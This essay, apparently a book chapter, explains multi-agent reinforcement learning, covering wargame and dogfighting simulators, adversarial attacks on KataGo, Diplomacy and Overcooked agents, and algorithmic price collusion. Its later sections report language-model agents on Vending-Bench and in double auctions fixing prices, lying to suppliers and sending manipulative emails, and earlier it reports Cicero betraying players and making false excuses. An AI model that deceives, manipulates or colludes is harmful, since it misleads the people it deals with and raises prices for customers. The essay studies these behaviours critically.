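| Scenario | Defending a coast | Stopping an armoured advance from the air |
| Parallel copies | 3 | 128 |
| Steps per second | 85 | 735 |
| Total training steps | 10.8 million | 40 million |
| Time for training and testing | 35.5 hours | 15.9 hours |
| Red's win rate after training | 85% | 91% |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because RET ran in many more copies and the scenarios differed. Licence fees also made it harder to use the commercial simulator for training. In RET, a human-written plan won only 27% of the time, so the trained agent's 91% win rate looks impressive.

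RET, however, leaves out morale, fatigue, maintenance and fuel, among other things. In one tactic that Chance and colleagues observed, Red's aircraft waited at the edge of the enemy's air-defence range until all those assigned to attack the defences could strike together. The simulator did not penalise the wait. Fuel might not matter much in a scenario that lasts an hour, but RET cannot show whether it does. Chance and colleagues also say that a real commander might reject the risks the agent took, and they intended RET for use alongside a more detailed simulator.

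They still consider the agent's plans useful as warnings of what an enemy might try. This use demands less of the agent than giving orders would. A planner who checks a suggested attack and finds that it depends on unlimited fuel loses some time, whereas an agent in command would have ordered the attack.

Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, use a simulator called Atlatl, whose combat rules are "purposefully simplistic" and involve no chance, so that they can test ideas quickly. An agent that switched to whichever of several behaviours it predicted would score highest did 62.6% better than the best single behaviour. Moving to a more realistic simulation is the last of the five parts of their research plan, so it is not yet known how much of that gain would carry over.

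### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air combat is the clearest case of such agents being used outside a simulator. In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning agent, built by the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The pilot flew in a virtual-reality simulator, so the contest showed that the agent was better at simulated dogfighting.

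According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme went from simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years. In December 2022, agents from four teams flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified for testing, with a safety pilot on board. The programme had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft, but skipped it. DefenseScoop reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A flew against another real aircraft. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacking nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour.

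Over those 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Moving from simulation to flight therefore took a great deal of engineering. Some of the changes may have corrected for differences between simulated and real flight, but others may have concerned safety limits or new manoeuvres. The published total doesn't separate them, so it doesn't measure how wrong the simulator was.

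An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the Air Force's agents after training "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The team can update an agent using data from one flight and fly it again within hours. Rajeswaran and colleagues recommend this cycle of running a policy in the real environment and using the results to correct what it learned in the model. The cycle is possible here because the physics of an F-16 are the same on every flight and the Air Force can spare one for testing.

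The simulation's largest omission was the task of finding and tracking the opponent. In the 2020 trials, the agents had complete knowledge of the situation, and a reporter raised this with the programme's manager, Colonel Ryan Hefron, at a press briefing. According to The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies*, he replied that the plan for the real flights had always been to pass information between the two aircraft over a data link, and acknowledged that a research programme has limitations. A real enemy would not transmit its position, and a pilot in a close fight has to work hard just to keep the other aircraft in sight. An agent that has always known its opponent's position has had no reason to learn how to search for it or what to do after losing it.

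*Training Environment for High Performance* (2025), by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, says the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. The paper also argues that testing on this one aircraft would take too much time and money for the Air Force's plan to buy more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft. It proposes another simulator, called Tunnel, which researchers can easily modify to test agents in a wider range of situations.

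More flights have started to fill one of these gaps. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes eight flights in which the X-62A made 27 autonomous interceptions while an onboard infrared sensor gave the agent live data about its target. The planned upgrades include a radar and more computing power.

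## Opponents as part of the environment

Other players are the hardest part of a strategic environment to model because they may change their behaviour as soon as the agent changes. A flaw in a simulated map, by contrast, stays the same while the agent learns to exploit it.

Take a game with two players. Let $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the learner takes action $a$ and the opponent takes action $b$. If the opponent follows a fixed policy ρ, the learner in effect faces the transition rule

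$$T_\rho(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The opponent's choices are now part of the environment's randomness, like the failed steps in the corridor example. Garrido-Merchán points out that this treatment is exact when the other players' strategies are fixed, in which case single-agent algorithms apply.

A mistake about the opponent is therefore a mistake in the environment model. If the designers' model of the opponent puts 1% of its probability on the wrong moves, then by the rule above the environment model puts at most 1% on the wrong next states. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% error can distort a policy's return by about half the possible maximum, according to Lobel and Parr's bound.

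If the opponent is learning too, the transition rule changes during training, a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors plays paper 1,000 times. It wins the first 500 games against an opponent that only plays rock, then loses the next 500 after the opponent switches to scissors. Its average result for paper is 0, which is wrong for both versions of the opponent.

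Some algorithms take their opponents' learning into account. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is like playing the two-shop game many times. Agents that learned independently always defected, the equivalent of cutting prices, but those that modelled how their actions would affect the other agent's learning learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and defecting only in response to a defection. A later method needed no explicit model of the opponent, and its agents learned a form of extortion that game theorists had identified about a decade earlier.

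### How a best response becomes easy to beat

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The learner's practice opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so the learner's best response is to play paper every time. An opponent that notices this will play scissors every time, and the learner will lose every game.

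Even a slight bias in the practice opponent can lead training to produce a completely predictable policy. If the opponent plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best response is still to always play paper. This earns an average of only 0.01 per game, but the agent is just as easy to beat as if the bias were large.

Choosing all three moves with equal odds earns 0 on average against anyone. That is safe, but it gains nothing from the opponent who favours rock. Which policy is better depends on how likely the opponent is to adapt. If the chance is $q$, always playing paper earns

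$$0.25(1-q) - q = 0.25 - 1.25q,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below 20%.

### Scripted opponents

The simplest practice opponent follows a fixed script. It takes little compute to run and gives repeatable results, but designers who use one assume that real opponents will behave much like it.

Ballard (2022), in *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, tested how trained agents perform when their opponents stop behaving as they did in training. Two teams of two or five units fought on a small hexagonal map. The blue team first learned to defeat a stationary enemy. Ballard then froze blue's strategy and trained a red team against it. Finally, the teams fought 100 more battles in which each blue unit moved randomly either 25% or 75% of the time.

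Over 304 runs of this experiment, red wiped out the altered blue team in an average of 32% of battles. In 59% of runs, it never did. The alteration made blue less predictable without teaching it a better strategy. Red's average win rate was 22%, 30% or 41%, depending on which of three learning algorithms Ballard used. These figures don't measure how much performance fell, because some red teams may have been weak to begin with. Training lasted for a preset 50 or 250 updates, and red did worse against larger blue teams.

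### Opponents fitted to recorded data

Designers can instead train a model to imitate recorded play, a method called behavioural cloning. The model resembles real opponents more closely than a script does, at least in situations the records cover. However, such models have played worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022). An agent trained against such a model can learn to rely on blunders that people rarely make.

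More data would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't show how people respond to a new strategy. In the server game, a defender trained on a log in which attackers strike server A 70% of the time would always guard A, and would lose once they switched to B. A log a thousand times longer would give a more precise estimate of the 70% but be just as misleading, because every attack in it was a response to the old defence. A cloned opponent can react to moves within a game, but its rule for reacting stays the same however the learner's strategy changes.

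### What self-play guarantees, and when

Self-play removes the need to model opponents in advance. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is a good training target because it guarantees the agent at least the value of the game in expectation against any opponent.

Let $u(\pi,\rho)$ be the agent's expected payoff when it plays π and its opponent plays ρ, and let π\* and ρ\* form an equilibrium. The opponent can't gain by switching from ρ\* to any other policy ρ. Since whatever the opponent gains the agent loses, the agent can't lose by the switch:

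$$u(\pi^*,\rho) \ge u(\pi^*,\rho^*) \quad \text{for every } \rho.$$

In a balanced game the right-hand side is zero, so an agent playing π\* at least breaks even on average. It also doesn't matter if the game has several equilibria, because they all give the same payoff and a policy from one is safe against a policy from any other.

Neither property carries over to general-sum games. In the version of the two-shop game with two equilibria, a shop trained to hold its price earns 0 against one trained to cut. That is less than it would earn in either equilibrium, even though each shop is playing an equilibrium strategy.

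The guarantee can also fail in a zero-sum game with three players. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and each then has an average payoff of 0. But if two of the players always match each other, a third who chooses at random differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per game.

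The guarantee also applies only to an agent that has reached an equilibrium of the correct game. In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute one, and self-play may stop well short of it.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned mainly through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could make only legal moves, but during training and play it could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

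Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Despite these results, the attacker loses to amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

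The rules were exact and the reward was correct, so neither explains the failure. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that ring-shaped groups are very rare in the training data and that the network wrongly applies patterns from ordinary groups to them. In self-play, KataGo trained against a very strong opponent that hardly ever tested this weakness.

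That gap in its practice supports the view that environments limit what agents achieve. But self-play is an algorithm, and a better one might have discovered the rings from the same rules. Wu also notes that people can usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network needs a great many, which suggests a weakness in how it learns.

### Training against a league

A league is a pool of opponents, usually past versions of the agent and policies trained to beat it. Training against a league is meant to stop the agent from forgetting how to handle old strategies while it learns to counter new ones. The pool of frozen versions of the agent in MiniHedgemony was a small league.

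One way to build a league is to solve the game among the policies already in the pool, train a best response to the solution, add it to the pool and repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the solution is to always play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three, the solution is to choose each with equal odds, and no new policy can beat that on average. An agent that trained only against its latest opponent would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

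This works so well because the game has only three moves. In Go, a league can't hold every strategy, so it protects the agent only against attacks similar to those in the league. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues may be more robust than self-play, but that they need more computing power.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested something close to a league. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The finished defender beat every earlier attacker. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, and it won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. When the defender searched 4,096, the same attacker won only 4% of games, so the training had made attacks harder.

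The table shows how this and other defences performed against attackers trained to beat them. The first two results are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defender | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, after some training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
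| KataGo in May 2024, after training on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defender, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer, a different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Almost all of these attackers still used some form of the ring trick. Defending against one fixed attack took little computing power. For example, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, though further training restored its success. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

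Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges most of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". In August 2026, KataGo's public training run began switching to transformers, which its developers say are stronger and more efficient. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to the ring trick, so the switch alone is no reason to expect KataGo to be immune. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing transformer and conventional layers resisted the original attacker better than a conventional network did, but a fixed attacker is easier to resist than one that can adapt to the new network.

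AI agents that can read and write code now allow similar contests in computer security. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an AI defender changed a program's source code to fix a weakness, and an AI attacker then tried again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. In one, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials.

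Such an attacker could serve as a practice opponent that adapts in ways no script or recording can. But it would still be a model of the real adversary, so a defender trained against it might learn to counter the model's habits and miss those of a human criminal. A league of such attackers would help only if it were varied enough. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) followed opposing robot programs through eight generations in each of two studies and found recurrent failures. It recommends retesting new versions against past opponents.

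### Diplomacy with people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. Only one can win outright, but success almost always requires cooperating with others. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presented DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a single agent based on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six agents based on human data. The game seems to have many equilibria, and DORA had learned one very different from how people play.

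In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so the average score is about 14%.

| Agent | How it trained | Average score with people | Average score among other AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 13% |
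| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 23% | 18% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play anchored to human play | 26% | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play anchored to human play | 27% | 28% |

The anchor is a penalty for departing from an imitation of human play. Let $h(a)$ be the probability that the imitation chooses action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the action's estimated value. After enough planning, the method chooses actions with probability

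$$\pi(a) \propto h(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but B is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, the policy chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. During planning, Diplodocus assumes that the players have a range of λ values, some close to human habits and others more calculating. It then uses a low value for its own moves, so it expects roughly human behaviour from others without being confined to it.

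Starting from human play was not enough. An agent that began by imitating people and then trained by ordinary self-play scored only 15% among other AI agents, and its play drifted away from human play during training. The evidence that anchoring beats a simple best response is less clear in games with people. Each score in that tournament has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. Among AI agents, the gap was larger and the standard errors were only about one point.

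Even Diplodocus, the anchored agent, relied on how people usually behave. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player quoted by Dharna and colleagues, recalled that it often played Germany as a naval power, which left its border with France weak. The strategy worked because most people playing France didn't see a fleet-based Germany as a threat and left it alone. If French players learned to attack, the opening could become a liability.

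Cicero, a related agent that negotiates in ordinary language, often stopped messaging players it was about to betray. Afterwards it would apologise for not having seen their messages in time. Zijlstra said this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't keep using the excuse on the same player.

### Partners in a kitchen

Other players can be hard to model even when everyone wants the same result. In research versions of the video game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for delivering dishes. They have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other, and there are many ways to do that.

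*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained by self-play, or with a population of other agents, did very well with copies of themselves. They did much worse with a model of human play than agents trained to work with that model, because they had learned to expect a partner who knew their routines. Tests with people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

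Later methods vary the partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) generates training partners and searches for ones that the agent works with badly. Unlike an attack on a Go program, this search needs limits, because the worst possible partner in a cooperative game is a saboteur, and training with saboteurs would teach an agent little about working with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchen layout as well as the partner, and its agent worked better with people than agents trained by earlier methods.

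Another approach is to have language models write programs that play the game, as in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), which used a newer version of Overcooked. The models were told to maximise only a program's score when paired with itself, yet the paper concludes that the programs could coordinate with unfamiliar partners. The models may have learned common conventions from human text, or the programs may have matched because similar models wrote them. Good coordination between these programs therefore doesn't show that they would work well with people.

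Human partners also change as they play. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played repeated rounds with an Overcooked agent gradually made a larger share of the deliveries and left the agent to put more of the onions in the pot. The number of dishes delivered stayed about the same, so the score alone would not have shown this change.

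## When each agent's reward is right and the joint result is not

The players in Overcooked share one reward, so whatever helps one helps the other. Agents with separate owners usually have separate rewards. Even if each owner specifies exactly what it wants and each agent pursues that competently in an accurate environment, the result can still be bad for the owners or for other people, because the rewards leave out each agent's effect on everyone else.

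In the pricing example, both shop owners reasonably want profit. If both shops hold their prices, they earn 3 each, but a shop that cuts alone earns 5 and its rival earns 0. Two well-trained agents therefore both cut their prices and earn 1 each.

### Rewarding each agent with the total

Suppose one company buys both shops and rewards each agent with the sum of the two payoffs.

| | Shop 2 holds | Shop 2 cuts |
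|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 holds | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Shop 1 cuts | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

If the other shop holds, holding now earns 6 and cutting earns 5. If the other shop cuts, holding earns 5 and cutting earns 2. Holding is therefore the best response in both cases, and the only equilibrium is for both shops to hold. The agents are now playing a different game, although the shops and their customers have not changed. Potential-based shaping could not have done this, because it preserves a game's equilibria.

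A smaller change to the reward can lead the two shops to choose different actions. Let each agent's reward be its own payoff plus $w$ times the other's. Against a shop that holds, holding earns $3+3w$ and cutting earns 5, so holding is better if $w$ is above 2/3. Against a shop that cuts, holding earns $5w$ and cutting earns $1+w$, so holding is better if $w$ is above 1/4. When $w$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, each shop does best by doing the opposite of the other, so if they don't randomise, one ends up holding while the other undercuts it.

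The sum also leaves out the customers. Suppose they gain 1 if both shops hold, 4 if one cuts and 8 if both cut. The total for everyone is then 7, 9 or 10. If each agent is rewarded with that total, cutting is the best response whether the other shop holds (9 against 7) or cuts (10 against 9). Mutual cooperation, which textbooks usually treat as the good outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, is a price cartel here and gives the lowest total. Somebody has to decide whose payoffs belong in the sum before changing the reward.

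### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Shops with separate owners can also end up holding their prices if they meet repeatedly and can see what the other charged before. Suppose each shop holds for as long as its rival does, and cuts forever after the rival's first cut. Holding earns 3 in every period, while cutting earns 5 once and 1 from then on. Holding is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{so} \quad \gamma \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

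An effective horizon of two periods is enough for firms to keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Economists knew that such strategies existed, but it was less clear whether learning programs would find them unaided.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table whose entries, $Q(s,a)$, estimate the discounted profit from charging price $a$ when last period's prices were $s$. After each period it updates the one entry it has just used:

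$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the profit it made and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. With the learning rate α at 0.15, the new entry is 85% old estimate and 15% new information. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but in period $t$ it picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β was 0.000004, so about two-thirds of prices were still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

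Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium price if the firms competed only once, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs chose from 15 prices across roughly that range and based each choice only on both firms' prices in the previous period. That gives 225 possible pairs of past prices and 3,375 table entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about demand.

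To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profits had moved from the competitive level $\pi^N$ towards the monopoly level $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Over 1,000 sessions, the average profit gain Δ was 85%. Under the demand formula, each firm makes about 0.223 per period at competitive prices and 0.337 at monopoly prices, so a gain of 85% means profits were about 44% higher than under competition. The programs rarely settled on the full monopoly price, and both charged the same price in every period in only about a quarter of sessions.

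Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, after which both followed the strategies they had learned. The other program responded by cutting its own price. Starting from 1.78, for instance, it dropped to about 1.54 on average, whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period. In most cases, prices had climbed back after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the deviating firm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

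This is milder than the strategy of cutting prices forever, which Calvano and colleagues never saw. They explain that while the programs are still experimenting, one will soon cut its price by chance, and a pair using that strategy would then be stuck with low prices.

### Objections to the pricing experiment

The programs learned slowly, needing 850,000 periods to settle down with typical settings, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that profits start to rise long before learning finishes, and that a firm could first train its program in a simulator. But a program trained that way has learned to coordinate with a simulated rival rather than the one it will face in the market. When the researchers paired programs that had trained with different rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most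 of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Calvano and colleagues might also have picked settings that favour collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the rate at which experimentation fades, and the profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. It also stayed above 70% when they changed the starting estimates. These checks are convincing for the settings they cover, but the rivals were still close copies of each other, and the researchers acknowledge that coordination may be easier between programs of the same class.

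One objection is that high prices may come from bad learning instead of collusion. Calvano and colleagues raise it against an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future also kept prices high. Such programs can't punish each other, so they had probably failed to find the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment under conditions where collusion should be impossible. When they reduced the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%, of which up to 12 percentage points could be due to the spacing of the available prices. Programs with no memory also priced almost competitively.

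They also checked whether each program's final strategy was a best response to the other's. In about half the sessions both were, and on average a program gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit. The programs did much worse in situations that never came up in normal play, so few pairs had strategies that were optimal in every situation.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argue in *Collusion by Mistake* that Q-learning's high prices can come from too little exploration. In their simulations, more thorough exploration led to more competitive prices, and more sophisticated programs exploited the seemingly collusive ones. Calvano and colleagues had found the opposite, that profits rose most when the programs explored extensively, so the result seems to depend on how the programs explore. Customers pay the same high price whether the programs are colluding or have learned badly, but a price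 that results from bad learning may not last, because a better-trained rival would profit from undercutting it.

### Petrol stations

Firms rarely disclose their pricing software, so evidence from real markets is indirect. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available in about 2017. They inferred that a station had adopted the software when its pricing changed abruptly, for example when it began adjusting prices more often.

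Adopting the software raised profit margins by about 9% on average at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without them. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped isolated stations too, so weaker competition is the more plausible explanation. But Assad and colleagues could not inspect the programs, which may not have used reinforcement learning. A fixed rule to match any price cut immediately could also discourage cuts.

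### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, because its training has already covered price wars. Its owner can also describe the goal in words instead of writing a reward function. The wording then partly replaces the reward and discount factor that a Q-learning program uses.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts four language models in charge of competing firms, each told to maximise its own cumulative profit "over the long run". The standing instructions give the costs, the permitted prices and the fact that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds, but nothing about customers or competition law. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses a prompt for the kind of market Calvano and colleagues studied. The prompt makes long-run profit the top priority, tells the model not to sacrifice it for short-term gains,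 and warns against always undercutting because that risks a price war. It contains no instruction to collude, but it tells the model to look far ahead and be wary of cutting prices, and tacit collusion is profitable under those conditions.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models played sellers and buyers in a market where both sides name prices and a trade takes place when a buyer's bid reaches a seller's asking price. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. They also colluded sooner and more strongly when pressed to make more profit, so pushing them harder towards their owner's goal made the result worse for buyers.

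It is unclear how much mixing different models would reduce collusion. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Keppo and colleagues, which found that collusion weakens when agents differ as much as they do in real markets. In the double auctions, however, mixed groups were not always less prone to collude than groups of identical models.

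### Cartels between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several language models, typically four, run rival vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The simulation was built by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave. Each model starts with $500, buys stock from suppliers, sets its own prices and can email the others or trade with them. The models don't learn from a reward during the simulation, but each is scored on its profit.

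The models' behaviour would be poor evidence if their instructions had told them to win by any means. The single-player prompt, published on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page, gives the model the primary goal of maximising profits and its bank balance, and adds: "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". In the arena, models may collaborate but are scored individually. Li and colleagues could read 52 of 58 stored copies of the arena instructions and found no terms related to deception or collusion in them. Those copies did not tell the models to fix prices or lie, or prohibit them from doing so.

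Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent each other over 20 simulated years. They used a language model to classify the emails and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim or an attempt to coordinate prices or divide up customers. Raising one's own prices and buying stock jointly did not count. By this measure, 12.6% of emails were misaligned, and every run had some. False claims were much more common than collusion.

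Claude Opus 4.6 sent one of the collusive emails to a rival. The email said that several operators had been discussing prices to keep margins healthy, suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts.

Misconduct also tended to spread. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high after a misaligned email, enough to turn a 12.6% chance into about 19%. Running low on stock was associated with a similar increase. These are correlations, and some of the emails may have had a common cause. Li and colleagues found no sign that stronger models singled out weaker ones, and a model's business skill did not predict how often it misbehaved.

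Agreements were often fragile. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which every model bought drinks for $1.50. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. If all customers go to the cheapest of three machines, undercutting by one cent raises a seller's share of sales from a third to all of them, while its margin falls only from 65 cents to 64. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, though here the defection benefited customers by lowering the price one cent.

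The instructions left the agents' conduct open, and the models behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena games in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share that proposed coordination was more than twice as high. In one game it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. It finished behind both other models.

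By September 2026, some newer models had stopped colluding. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But it still lied to suppliers, as did GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged the lower prices.

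GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, had the highest average balance in the single-player version, at $15,515. So a capable model doesn't have to cheat to do well when it is scored only on profit. But such a score gives it no reason not to cheat, so whether it does depends on the habits it brings from earlier training.

### A level generator that takes sides

Designers sometimes create a conflict between agents on purpose. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced PAIRED, a method for producing training levels automatically. A generator builds a level, such as a maze, and two learners attempt it. The designers want to train one of them, the protagonist. The other is called the antagonist, and the generator's reward is the gap between their scores:

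$$R_{\text{generator}} = \text{score of antagonist} - \text{score of protagonist}.$$

A generator rewarded only for making the protagonist fail would build mazes with no way out. Under PAIRED, both learners score zero on an impossible maze, so the generator gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, which are the ones the protagonist can learn from.

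The generator's reward therefore favours the antagonist. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.7 in one maze, while in another they score 0.5 and 0. The gap is 0.2 in the first maze and 0.5 in the second, so the generator gets a higher reward for the second, although both learners do worse there. Lowering the protagonist's score increases the generator's reward as much as raising the antagonist's score by the same amount.

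This works as long as the protagonist can catch up. Dennis and colleagues proved that if all three agents reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy minimizes its largest shortfall from the best possible score. Their agents also coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or on mazes built only to make them fail. But training may not reach an equilibrium. If the antagonist hasn't yet learned to solve a useful maze, the generator gets no reward for building it. If the antagonist learns much faster than the protagonist, the generator can keep earning large rewards from mazes that are too hard for the protagonist. No agent is rewarded for the protagonist's progress, so the designers have to check for it separately.

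### Changing rewards, market rules or constraints

Changing the rewards is the most direct remedy when one owner controls all the agents, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 team. Even identical rewards don't guarantee coordination, though. Garrido-Merchán points out that agents that learn separately may each aim for a different joint action when several are equally good.

Shared rewards are also unstable when the agents have separate owners. If both agents are rewarded for the shops' joint profit, both hold and each shop earns 3. Either owner could then earn 5 by switching its agent back to being rewarded for its own shop's profit. Each owner would need assurance that the other won't do this, but competing firms that promised each other to reward joint profit would be forming a cartel.

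Market rules can work without the owners' goodwill because they change what each agent earns by pursuing its original reward. In the repeated shop game with a discount factor of 0.95, holding the price beats cutting it only if holding is worth at least 1.2 per period. Holding pays 3, so an expected fine of more than 1.8 per period would break up the cartel. If the authorities have a 1% chance of catching the cartel in any period, the fine has to exceed 180, or 60 periods of a shop's cartel profits.

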